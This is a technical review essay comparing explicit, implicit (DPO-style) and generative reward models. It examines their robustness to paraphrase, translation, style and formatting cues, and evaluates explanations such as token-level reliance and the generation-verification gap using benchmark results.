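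In another respect, "token-level shift" fits better than the use of two separate benchmarks suggests. Both benchmarks take their problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. If GPT-4 rewrote the same human solutions that RewardBench uses, the correct solutions in the two benchmarks are versions of each other. The incorrect solutions have different authors and may contain different mistakes.

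The shared problems also cast doubt on what the accuracies measure. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) describes RewardMATH as having one correct and nine incorrect solutions per question, which makes nine pairs per problem and 4,500 in all. Razin and colleagues drew their training and test pairs at random, after removing long ones. If they drew pairs without regard to the problem, and if one ignores the length filter, at least one of the eight other pairs about the same problem would be in the training set for nearly nine in ten test pairs:

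$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1000}{4500}\right)^{8}\approx0.87$$

Judging from how the two datasets were put together, the reward model would usually have seen the correct solution in a held-out RewardMATH pair during training. It could reach 97% by recognising that solution, without checking any mathematics. According to AceMath, most existing reward models pick the correct RewardMATH solution out of ten about 30% of the time or less. Picking one out of ten is harder than ranking a pair, but 97% after only 1,000 training pairs still seems high for models of this size.

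On RewardBench, the explicit model may have recognised the correct answers to problems from its training set even though the solutions were worded differently. That would be a good example of generalising through representations, but it would show less about judging unfamiliar mathematics. The correct answer often consists of the same tokens in both benchmarks, so an implicit model could also have recognised it, but it still ranked the pairs no better than chance.

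The explicit model's 98.8% may also be partly due to style. AceMath suggests that differences in style and content partly explain why reward models often exceed 95% on these pairs. Kim and colleagues cite findings that about 20% of the annotations in the dataset these pairs come from are wrong. If that meant a fifth of the rejected solutions were correct, a model that judged correctness perfectly would have to guess on those pairs and would score about 90%. Kim and colleagues also found that one of the best models on RewardBench, Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, scored lower on RewardMATH than the model that came last on RewardBench. A high score on RewardBench's mathematics pairs is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning.

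A cleaner test would split RewardMATH by problem, so that no problem appears in both parts. The same language model would then paraphrase the held-out solutions, both chosen and rejected, without changing their content.

### Where the implicit model does better

The chat-trained implicit model scored 9.9 points higher than the explicit one on average across the three mathematics and code sets. Explicit models had no distinct advantage under domain shift, as Razin and colleagues had expected, which counts against the idea that implicit models are simply weaker. But the token account does not predict the implicit model's lead. Razin and colleagues suppose that other factors contributed and leave them to future research.

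The implicit model led by 22.4 points on RewardBench mathematics and 7.6 on RewardBench code, while the two types were level on RewardMATH. Three quarters of its average lead therefore comes from RewardBench mathematics, where the chosen and rejected solutions differ most obviously in style. If the implicit model were better at judging mathematics, it should also have led on RewardMATH, which uses the same pool of problems. More likely, something in its training on chat made it favour the human solutions, or their format, and the explicit model did not acquire the same preference.

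On RewardBench mathematics, the explicit model won four of the 18 comparisons even though its average was 22 points lower, so results must have varied widely between starting models or runs. One might also expect such variation if accuracy depended on whether a model happened to prefer one of two styles.

The implicit model's advantage on code is harder to dismiss. It appeared after training on chat (83.0% against 75.4%) and was larger after training on mathematics (74.0% against 60.4%), where the implicit model scored higher in 16 of 18 comparisons. Lin and colleagues had found an exception that also favoured the implicit model on the reasoning part of RewardBench, using different models and training data.

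Perhaps reliance on individual tokens helps with code. A single wrong operator can break a program, and the implicit reward has a separate term for every token, whereas the explicit model must represent the error in one final vector. The rewards for the two programs in a pair were also closer together, relative to their overall spread, than those for two chat responses, as one would expect if the programs differed in only a few places. However, an explicit model that averaged the representations at all positions showed much the same pattern as the ordinary one, which counts against this explanation. To test it, one could compare the two types of model on pairs of programs that differ by one token and on pairs that solve the problem in different ways.

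The chat results after training on mathematics are weak evidence about domain shift in either direction. The explicit and implicit models both scored below 50% on all four chat sets, so neither had learned anything useful for them. The generative model scored slightly higher, at 53 to 55%, and beat the implicit model in at least 15 of the 18 comparisons on each set. On code, it again scored below the implicit model, by 9.5 points.

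## Other explanations of the gap between implicit and explicit reward models

An implicit reward model is also a language model that can write responses. Raising the reward of a chosen response means making it more probable, so training seems to require the model to produce good responses as well as recognise them. Producing them is often harder, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. For example, checking a completed Sudoku takes a minute or two, but filling one in may take an hour. If this gap explains why implicit reward models rank responses less accurately, their reliance on tokens may matter little.

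### The case for the generation-verification gap

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-developed version of this idea. It starts from a puzzle about RLHF and DPO. Both methods learn from the same preference pairs, so RLHF's explicit reward model can't add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues proved that both methods produce the same language model if the explicit and implicit formulas can express the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. The version of this result with a reference model also assumes that the language model can represent that optimum.

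In practice, training an explicit reward model first works better than training the language model directly on the human preference pairs. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to write summaries, using DPO in both arms so that the optimiser couldn't explain any difference in results. One arm used the human preference pairs. In the other, the language model wrote 25 new summaries per prompt, and an explicit reward model trained on the same human pairs picked the best and worst to form a new pair. GPT-4o preferred the summaries from the second arm.

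One explanation is that a function that recognises good summaries is simpler than a language model that writes them, and that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. In a maze, for example, a model that judges routes only has to learn to prefer those that reach the goal without crossing a wall, while a model that walks the maze has to learn the right direction at every cell. An implicit reward model is more like the model that walks the maze, because its reward is a sum of one term per token.

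This is mainly a claim about the language models that DPO and RLHF produce. But Swamy and colleagues also measured how accurately reward models rank held-out pairs from the same source as the training data. Explicit reward models did best, implicit ones without a reference model came second, and standard implicit ones came last. Swamy and colleagues attribute these differences, too, to the implicit model having to learn something more complex, so their explanation competes directly with the token account.

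They have some evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. For picking the best of N summaries, an explicit reward model much smaller than the language model did nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one was not clearly better. These results fit the explanation, but noise in the preference labels could also have kept the larger reward models from doing better.

### Ranking responses that the model can't write

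Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can rank responses correctly without learning to generate correct ones. Their proof uses the fact that an implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed, not how high it is.

Suppose that every response to a prompt $x$ is either correct or incorrect, and let $\mathcal C(x)$ be the set of correct ones. A reward model verifies with margin $\delta$ if every correct response gets a reward at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. To build such a model, take the reference model, multiply the probability of each correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and divide all probabilities by a constant $Z(x)$ so that they add up to one again. The rewards are then

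$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}\delta-\beta\ln Z(x) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ -\beta\ln Z(x) & \text{if } y \text{ is incorrect}\end{cases}$$

and the gap between them is exactly $\delta$. Since $Z(x)$ is greater than one, the total probability of a correct response obeys

$$\pi(\mathcal C(x)\mid x)\;\le\;e^{\delta/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal C(x)\mid x)$$

With $\delta/\beta=5$, the factor is about 148. If the reference model gives correct responses a total probability of $10^{-12}$, the new model gives them at most about $1.5\times10^{-10}$. It would take nearly seven billion samples, on average, to see a correct response, even though the implicit reward ranks every pair correctly.

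Razin and colleagues conclude more generally that, for tasks that grow harder with prompt length, an implicit model can be a perfect verifier without being an efficient generator. They call a language model an efficient generator if its chance of a correct response shrinks no faster than polynomially with prompt length. If the reference model's chance shrinks exponentially, multiplying it by a constant doesn't change that.

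The size of the constant matters, though, because the factor $e^{\delta/\beta}$ is also a minimum. If a model verifies with margin $\delta$, the probability of each correct response must have changed by a factor at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as large as that of any incorrect response. Adding up over all responses gives a lower bound on the odds of a correct one:

$$\frac{\pi(\mathcal C(x)\mid x)}{1-\pi(\mathcal C(x)\mid x)}\;\ge\;e^{\delta/\beta}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal C(x)\mid x)}{1-\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal C(x)\mid x)}$$

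Razin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01. A margin of 0.276 then gives $\delta/\beta=27.6$, which is enough to raise a probability of $10^{-12}$ to about one half. The Bradley-Terry loss at that margin is still 0.56, not far below its starting value of 0.69. Training usually lowers the loss much further. In the chat experiments it fell below 0.04, and a single pair with that loss has a reward gap of about 3.2. An implicit model with that gap between every correct and every incorrect response would almost always write correct ones.

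So the intuition behind the generation-verification explanation has some basis, because verifying with a large margin against every possible wrong answer does require the ability to generate right ones. But accuracy requires only a positive margin, however small, and the theorem shows that a model can achieve this without that ability.

Each preference pair contains only one rejected response, so the model can fit the pair just by making that response much less probable. The lost probability can go to responses that appear in no pair. *3D-Properties* lists a drastic drop in the likelihood of rejected responses among the typical effects of DPO.

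### Hamiltonian cycles

The theorem has another weakness as an account of real reward models, because it shows that a suitable probability distribution exists but not that a network can represent it or that gradient descent would find it. Razin and colleagues therefore tested a task involving Hamiltonian cycles, which has a large generation-verification gap. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route is easy, since each step must follow an edge of the graph, but no one knows an efficient method for finding such routes in general.

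Each prompt listed the vertices and edges of a random ten-vertex graph that contained at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The chosen response was an ordering of the vertices that forms a cycle, and the rejected response was an ordering that doesn't. Starting from Pythia-1B, Razin and colleagues trained both types of reward model on 1,000 graphs, updating all weights over 15 passes, and tested them on 200 new graphs. These are averages over three runs:

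| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training graphs | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy on test graphs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The test accuracies differ by fewer than three graphs out of 200, so the implicit model wasn't really better. But it was no worse, on a task where the generation-verification explanation predicts a clear disadvantage. The results were similar for graphs with 8 or 12 vertices, and for other edge densities, learning rates and values of $\beta$.

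This answers the objection about existence for one task, because Razin and colleagues used ordinary training, not construction by hand, to get an implicit reward model that ranks well but can't generate correct responses. It doesn't show that training finds such a model for summaries or chat, where "correct" has no sharp definition and responses are much longer.

The claim that the model can't generate correct Hamiltonian cycles also depends on the number of samples. Razin and colleagues sampled one response per prompt, or 1,200 per run, and found no correct cycles in three runs. If the true success rate was the same in every run, it could still be as high as about 1 in 1,200 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For comparison, if a graph has only one Hamiltonian cycle, 20 of the 3,628,800 orderings of its vertices describe it, so a random ordering has a 1 in 181,440 chance of being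 correct. Training could have made correct cycles a hundred times more likely than that without any appearing in the samples. More samples per prompt, or the probabilities that the model assigns to known cycles, would show whether it did. But even a success rate of 1 in 1,200 is far below the 99% ranking accuracy, so the results would still contradict the claim that good ranking requires good generation.

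The test may also have made verification very easy. The graphs had 17 of the 45 possible edges on average. If the rejected orderings were random, each step would follow an existing edge with probability of about 0.38, and a reward model that checked five of the ten steps would catch over 99% of the bad routes. Rejected routes with a single missing edge would be a harder test, and might show a difference between the two types of reward model.

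Swamy and colleagues argue that an implicit model needs more data because it has to learn a more complex function, not that it must generate well before it can rank. When both types of model score close to 100% after 1,000 examples, a moderate difference in data needs would be invisible. Training on 50 or 100 graphs could reveal it.

The result of this test fits the token account but is weak evidence for it. The chosen and rejected responses contain the same ten numbers, and the test responses use no new tokens, so the test involves no change of wording that could hurt an implicit model.

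Razin and colleagues accept that generation-verification gaps may help explain why language models trained with DPO do worse than those trained with RLHF, but deny that the gaps explain the difference in ranking accuracy. They also suggest that the reliance on tokens could be another reason for DPO's weaker results, since the language model that DPO produces also defines the implicit reward.

### Unfinished responses and the reference model

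Two other differences between the reward formulas could contribute to the gap. The implicit reward uses the representations of unfinished responses, which might be misleading because they don't capture the full response's meaning. It also depends on a reference model.

Razin and colleagues tested both possibilities with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback. They applied the explicit model's linear head to the average of the representations after each token, so that it would share the supposed handicap of using unfinished responses. They removed the reference model from the implicit model by using $\ln\pi(y\mid x)$ alone as the reward. Neither change made much difference. Both explicit versions were more robust to paraphrase and translation than both implicit versions, while the implicit versions did as well or better on mathematics and code.

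These tests are useful but imperfect. The average still includes the representation of the complete response, and the same vector $u$ scores every position, whereas an implicit model uses a different matrix row for each token. Removing the reference model also removed the factor $\beta$, which made the reward a hundred times more sensitive to changes in log probability. The gap remained after both changes, so neither the reference model nor the size of $\beta$ seems to be its main cause. The evidence comes from one language model with three runs per version.

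The reference model may contribute to the gap. In the summarisation experiments by Swamy and colleagues, implicit reward models were more accurate without it, but still less accurate than explicit ones.

The test doesn't rule out the exception Razin and colleagues make for responses whose last word reverses the meaning, such as "Mixing bleach and ammonia is safe, said nobody." Such sentences are presumably too rare in UltraFeedback to affect the averages.

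### Data, capacity and rare tokens

Several other explanations hold that implicit rewards are harder to estimate, but do not claim that the model must learn to generate. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides the performance difference between RLHF and DPO into two parts. The first would remain even with perfect optimisation, and depends on which reward functions and which language models the networks can represent. Either method can perform better in this respect, depending on whether the range of reward functions or the range of language models is too limited.

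The second part of the gap comes from having a finite number of preference pairs. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the true reward is sparse, meaning that only a few of many possible features affect it, and prove that RLHF needs significantly fewer samples than DPO to recover an effective reward model in this case. If only 3 features out of 1,000 matter, a method that can exploit sparsity has to find those 3 and estimate their weights, while one that can't has to estimate all 1,000 weights.

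Razin and colleagues object that the result relies on non-standard formulas for the reward models and on an estimation method tailored to the particular true reward. The result shows that the two kinds of model can need different amounts of data, but it doesn't show that they do in ordinary reward model training. A shortage of data could still help to explain why Razin and colleagues' implicit models did worse on ordinary held-out chat after training on only 2,000 pairs.

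This explanation fits the Persona experiment less well. A reward model would learn nothing new about "certainly" from more statements with the same four answers, "yes", "sure", "no" and "never". The explicit models were trained on exactly the same answers and still ranked the paraphrases correctly. They had information about the new wording from before preference training, which the implicit models apparently couldn't use.

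*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, an ICML 2025 workshop paper, gives three reasons for the gap: good answers are harder to generate than to distinguish from bad ones, the DPO objective takes a larger model to fit well, and large vocabularies with many rare tokens make learning inefficient. The Hamiltonian cycle result is evidence against the first reason as a general explanation.

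Capacity can't fully explain the gap either, because the implicit models trained on chat fitted their training pairs as well as the explicit models but still did worse on new responses. Limited capacity might matter more with hundreds of thousands of pairs, which are harder to fit.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, presented at ICLR 2026, argues that if no language model of the given architecture can express the true reward, DPO can only approximate it. The approximation depends strongly on which pairs are in the data, and it can reverse some preferences. A good fit to 2,000 training pairs doesn't rule this out, since a model may fit them all and still be unable to match the true reward everywhere. But an explicit reward model can also be too limited to express the true reward, so this explains the gap only if the implicit formula is more restrictive in practice.

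The point about rare tokens comes closest to the token account. Suppose 4,000 training responses contain 200 tokens each, and token frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the thousandth most common token is a thousand times rarer than the most common one. About half of a 128,000-token vocabulary would then occur less than once on average in the training set. The rows for these tokens in the unembedding matrix would receive little direct information about which responses are better. An explicit model's head has no separate parameters for each token, so it doesn't have this problem.

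### When the language model prefers the rejected response

The objection to DPO in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, that the trained language model may still prefer the rejected response, doesn't explain the gap, because the implicit reward can rank such pairs correctly. Write $d_\pi$ for $\ln\pi(y^+\mid x)-\ln\pi(y^-\mid x)$, which is positive if a language model $\pi$ prefers the chosen response. The paper defines an "undesirable solution space" of language models with

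$$d_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}<d_\pi<0$$

The gap between the two implicit rewards is $\beta(d_\pi-d_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})$, which is positive for every model in this set. For example, if the rejected response is 1,000 times as probable as the chosen one before training and 10 times as probable after, then with $\beta=0.01$ the chosen response's implicit reward is higher by $0.01\times\ln 100\approx0.05$.

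An implicit reward model without a reference model ranks by $d_\pi$ alone, so the same failure would lower its accuracy. This is a reason to keep the reference model in the formula, but accuracy on summaries improved without it. Perhaps reference models seldom prefer the rejected summary by such a wide margin.

The paper also argues that training can get stuck in this set because the gradient becomes weak. For a single pair, the size of the gradient depends on the factor $\sigma(-\beta(d_\pi-d_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}))$. This factor is one half at the start of training, however wrong the reference model is, and in the example it has fallen only to about 0.49. With a $\beta$ this small, a vanishing gradient is unlikely to explain why the language model stays in the set.

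### Which explanations can be true together

The Hamiltonian cycle result contradicts the claim that an implicit reward model must be able to generate correct responses to rank them. It is compatible with the weaker claim that implicit rewards take more data to learn. That claim is also compatible with the token account, and may even describe the same thing. If a model has to learn separately that "yes", "sure" and "certainly" are all good answers, it needs more examples than a model that can treat them as the same answer.

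If the gap comes from a general shortage of data, more pairs with familiar wording should narrow it on paraphrases, but if it comes from reliance on tokens, the new pairs have to contain new wording. Under either explanation, unfinished responses, the reference model and a lack of capacity on large datasets could each add to the gap.

Explanations that imply implicit rewards are harder to learn in every domain are hard to reconcile with the results on code. Writing a correct program is usually harder than recognising one, so the generation-verification explanation predicts that implicit models should do worse than explicit ones on code. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, implicit models did better on code, whether they were trained on chat or on mathematics. The token account at least doesn't imply that they should do worse.

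## Surface cues in explicit and generative reward models

Besides meaning, a hidden representation encodes a text's language, length and style, and to some extent its individual words. A language model needs this information to predict the next token. For example, it can't continue a French sentence well if the representation doesn't indicate that the sentence is French. This complicates the token account, which rests on the premise that hidden representations encode meaning more than wording.

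A linear head can use any of this information. Let $v$ be a unit vector that points from the representations of short responses towards those of long ones. Moving a representation a distance $d$ along $v$ changes the explicit reward by

$$d\,\langle u,v\rangle$$

whatever the content of the response. If the chosen responses in the training pairs tend to be longer, training will probably make this inner product positive, much as the head in the earlier two-dimensional example learned formality. *HARVE* (2026) estimates such a direction by contrasting the final hidden states of the longest and the shortest quarter of responses. It describes the direction as a mixture of length, elaboration, complex vocabulary and confidence.

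*Structured but Silent* (2026) also gives direct evidence that representations hold more than wording. Classifiers trained on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B predicted which capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, they were 12 to 23 percentage points more accurate than a classifier whose only input was which words occurred. This supports the premise for language models in general, but preference training may still lead the reward head to use style instead of meaning if style separates the training pairs.

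### Rewording prompts and responses

Wu and colleagues measured how well reward models keep their rankings when the surface of the text changes. Their benchmark, reWordBench, applies 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench. Some put the text into a fixed template, others imitate natural variation such as paraphrases and typos, and the rest target code, mathematics or safety. Wu and colleagues tested seven explicit reward models and three generative ones. These generative models receive both responses in one prompt and choose "A" or "B", whereas some other generative reward models answer "Yes" or "No" about one response at a time.

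Here are some of the results for three models, as accuracy in per cent before and after each change:

| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B (explicit) | InternLM2-Reward 20B (explicit) | Skywork-Critic 70B (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 89 → 89 | 93 → 92 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Five round trips through Spanish | 90 → 75 | 88 → 74 | 92 → 79 |
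| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
| "# bad" in the chosen program, "# good" in the rejected one | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |

Extra quotation marks, spaces around punctuation or a random web address lowered accuracy by at most two points in any of the ten models. The contradictory comments in the last row caused the largest drop, a near-complete reversal from 96% to 10% in GRM-Llama3.2-3B, an explicit model with 3 billion parameters.

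That drop is poor evidence of reliance on wording. The comments don't change how the programs run, but "# bad" is a statement about the code, so a model could be misled by its meaning rather than its wording. Look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "е" in place of a Latin "e", produce different tokens, so the model may not recognise the word. Accuracy near 50% then suggests that the representation has lost the meaning rather than that the head has learned a cue.

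Paraphrase bears more directly on the question. If Skywork-Reward 8B ranks 91 of 100 pairs correctly before paraphrase and 75 after it, at least 16 rankings must have changed. At most 34 can have changed, because no more than nine could go from wrong to correct and no more than 25 from correct to wrong. So at least 66 rankings stayed the same. This is consistent with the premise that paraphrase mostly preserves the direction from the rejected to the chosen response, at least as far as the reward head responds to it. But a model that followed meaning alone would have changed almost none of its rankings, unless many of the paraphrases were faulty.

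These losses are somewhat larger than the 6.5 points that Razin and colleagues' explicit models lost on paraphrased chat. Wu and colleagues paraphrased the prompts as well as the responses, which may account for part of the difference. They also trained a reward model of their own, for which they report paraphrase separately from the other transformations:

| Part of RewardBench | Drop under paraphrase | Drop under other transformations |
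|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Chat Hard | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 9.1 |

The main finding of reWordBench, that reward models are brittle, comes largely from changes other than paraphrase. The `\boxed{}` pattern in the mathematics pairs is a clearer example of a token-level cue. When Wu and colleagues swapped the answer formats, InternLM2-Reward's score did not drop. Skywork-Reward 8B lost 22 points but still ranked most pairs correctly, so it seems to have used other information as well as the format.

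*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' preferences persist under paraphrase. In its pairs, the chosen response meets a particular user's requirements and the rejected one doesn't, and classifiers that saw only stylistic features couldn't reliably distinguish the two. This shows that the models can rank by content when style doesn't help, but not that they ignore style, because style couldn't have improved their accuracy on these pairs.

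### Rewording only the goal

Changing the prompt while keeping the response fixed is easiest when the response isn't text. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, did this with recordings of robots. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, receives a recording and a written goal such as "place the radish in the pink bowl", and rates the robot's progress from 1 to 5. The benchmark has 2,390 recordings, with about nine paraphrases of the goal for each. Three other language models checked every paraphrase, and a comparison with human judgements suggests that fewer than 1% of the paraphrases kept after this check changed the goal's meaning.

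Jeung and colleagues counted a contradiction if the same recording got a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. The percentages of recordings with a contradiction were:

| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action reworded as goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3 | 56.3 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3 | 20.4 | 30.0 |
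| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.3 | 19.2 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 20.3 | 22.8 | 25.7 |
| RoboReward-4B | 3.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |

These figures depend on the number of paraphrases, since one deviating score among nine counts as a contradiction. A single paraphrase of the kind in the last column reversed GPT-5.1's verdict only about 10% of the time. Even so, changing only the wording of the goal sometimes changes the verdict.

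Larger models were not reliably more stable. Jeung and colleagues conclude that contradictions tend to increase with size, but in the Qwen family the 32-billion-parameter model had fewer than the 8-billion one. Explicit reasoning before the score had no consistent effect either. It reduced contradictions for GPT-5.1 but increased them for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B.

RoboReward-4B, trained specifically to score robot recordings, was far more stable than the general models. It may have had an advantage, because the recordings come from a benchmark by its developers. Still, the result suggests that training on rewards can make a model less sensitive to wording, perhaps because the scores in its training data depend on what the robot did.

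These results are relevant to the premise about representations. A goal can affect a recording's score only through the representations that the network computes from both, so paraphrasing the goal must change these representations enough to turn a failing score into a passing one. Because only the prompt changes, the results don't show whether reward models respond to the tokens of a response.

### Style against substance

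*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measures a preference for long or well-formatted responses, which paraphrase tests can miss. It contains correct and incorrect responses in three styles: a short summary, a detailed text, and the same detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of them. In the chat part, for example, Liu and colleagues had it insert factual errors into its own correct answers.

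Each prompt gives nine comparisons. In the normal ones, both responses have the same style. In the hard ones, the incorrect response is longer or better formatted, and in the easy ones the correct response is. A reward model that judged only correctness would score equally well on all three. These are some of the accuracies:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (explicit) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
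| Nemotron-340B-Reward (explicit) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B (explicit) | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B (implicit) | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 |

Skywork-Reward had the highest average of all the models, but it did slightly worse than chance on hard pairs, where style and substance conflict. Its accuracy on these pairs was lowest in mathematics (28.4%) and code (30.7%). According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the overall score weights chat, code, mathematics and safety equally, so the model must have averaged about 64% on hard chat and safety pairs. The short mathematical solutions are summaries of the long ones, so the model may have penalised them for missing steps. This would be reasonable when both solutions are correct, but it does not justify preferring a wrong solution to a correct one.

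The two models in the last rows have almost the same normal accuracy, and both drop to 34–38% on hard pairs. They differ in base model and training data, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the results give no sign that the explicit formula protects against a preference for length and formatting.

Liu and colleagues also give an example of the opposite failure to relying on a token-level cue, in which the reward barely changes when a single word makes a response wrong. One response to a question about Schrödinger's cat correctly says that it illustrates quantum superposition, and another wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". URM-LLaMa-3-8B, an explicit model, gave the correct response a reward of 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause to the wrong response raised its reward to 4.66. An implicit reward has a separate term for the changed word, which might help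 in such cases, although Liu and colleagues did not test this.

Other stylistic effects seem small. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. Such preferences accounted for about 1% of the variance in reward rankings on average, and 4 to 16% for individual reward models.

### Every token in the vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten explicit reward models on single-token responses. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a response, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.

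The highest-scoring tokens show that the head can score different tokens alike. For a model based on Gemma 2B, four spellings of "love", which differ in a capital letter or a leading space, got rewards between 4.28 and 4.34. For a model based on Llama 3.2 3B, however, "LOVE" got 3.25 and "love" got 2.28, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations of that model's rewards over the vocabulary.

An explicit model's rewards also depend on the prompt, so it is not just a list of good and bad words. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, words with negative associations got the higher rewards. But many tokens scored badly both for this prompt and for "the greatest thing ever", where some of the lowest scores went to words for groups of people. In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest reward of all tokens for the "greatest thing" prompt.

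Christian and colleagues suspect that such words occur disproportionately in the rejected or unsafe responses of the training data. If so, the explicit models learned the kind of token-level cue that implicit models are supposed to learn. The word changes the representation, and training can make the reward head give a lower score in response to that change. Nobody checked the training data for this, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

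The models also tended to give common words higher rewards. For the "greatest" prompt, the association was significant in eight of the ten models. This could be because positive words are more common in English. When Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive a word is, the association remained significant in five models. For a prompt about "the best thing ever", the same control reduced the number of models with a significant association from ten to two, but for "the worst thing ever" the number rose from seven to eight. Christian and colleagues suggest that some information about word frequency leaks from the language model into the reward model, which would be unsurprising because pretraining teaches the network to predict how likely words are.

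One-word answers are unusual input for reward models, and most vocabulary entries are fragments of words or code that no one would give as an answer. The low scores show a word's effect on its own, not its effect in a 300-word response. Christian and colleagues also did not score the vocabulary with implicit reward models, so it is unknown whether those would show stronger effects.

### The same content in other languages

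A reward model that follows hidden representations should handle translation better than one that follows surface tokens. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) showed that a reward model trained in one language can be used to improve a language model in another. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared such transfer with training in the target language. They translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained explicit reward models on each version, starting from Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B.

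The models trained on English did better in every target language than the models trained in that language, by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average. In Korean, for instance, the English-trained Llama model ranked 71.6% of pairs correctly and the Korean-trained one 67.3%. An explicit head can therefore use much of what it learned in one language for text in another with a different script. English may have had an advantage because machine translation had damaged the other training sets. On Chinese chat, however, the English-trained Llama model scored 54.7%, against 68.7% for the Chinese-trained one.

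Transfer across languages is far from complete. The accuracy of ArmoRM-8B, an explicit model released by other researchers, fell from 90.4% in English to 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese. Generative models also lost accuracy. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 86.7% in English to 72.1% in Chinese. ArmoRM-8B's drop in Spanish is about the same size as the drop Razin and colleagues found for explicit models, though they translated only the responses.

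To find out what training does to the representations, Hong and colleagues took a text in five languages and stacked the five final hidden states into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\dots\ge\sigma_5$. They then computed

$$f=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1+\sigma_2+\sigma_3+\sigma_4+\sigma_5}$$

$f$ is 1 if all five vectors point in the same direction, and one fifth if they are perpendicular and equally long. Training on English kept $f$ closest to its value in the original language model, and training on Korean raised it most. Hong and colleagues conclude that a reward model generalises better if training preserves the original representations.

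A value of $f=1$ wouldn't show that a model represents pure meaning. Such a representation would be the same in every language and give $f=1$, but $f$ would also be 1 if training had made the representations of all texts alike, whatever their meaning. The measure can't distinguish these cases because it compares only translations of the same text. Distinguishing them would also require comparing texts with different meanings in the same language.

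A second line of work shows that the head does respond to language itself. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) scored the same prompts and responses in 23 languages with four reward models and four language models prompted to act as judges. Both kinds of model gave the same content systematically different scores in different languages. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores, and the reward models scored English lowest.

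Accuracy hardly reveals this. Suppose that the reward is the sum of a term for content and a constant $b_L$ for the language:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+b_L$$

The term $b_L$ cancels when two responses in the same language are compared, but not when responses in different languages are compared or when every response above a fixed reward is accepted. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a reward model scored the better answer to a loaded question higher in both English and Ukrainian. But the worse answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so only the Ukrainian version passed the same threshold. Across languages, the share of responses above a common threshold differed by up to 43 percentage points.

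Evidence is mixed on whether reward models favour familiar text. Christian and colleagues found higher rewards for common words, but Zhou and colleagues found higher rewards for less common languages and for text to which the underlying language model assigned lower probability. Language still predicted the score after Zhou and colleagues controlled for uncertainty. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also found that reward models score inconsistently across languages, and suggests the mix of languages in pretraining as a possible cause. None of these studies included implicit reward models.

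### Explicit and implicit models on the same data

Liu and colleagues did compare explicit and implicit reward models on RM-Bench, using models from the Tulu 2.5 series with the same preference data. The result runs against the usual gap. These are average accuracies over all styles and domains:

| Training data | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, without its reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
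| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

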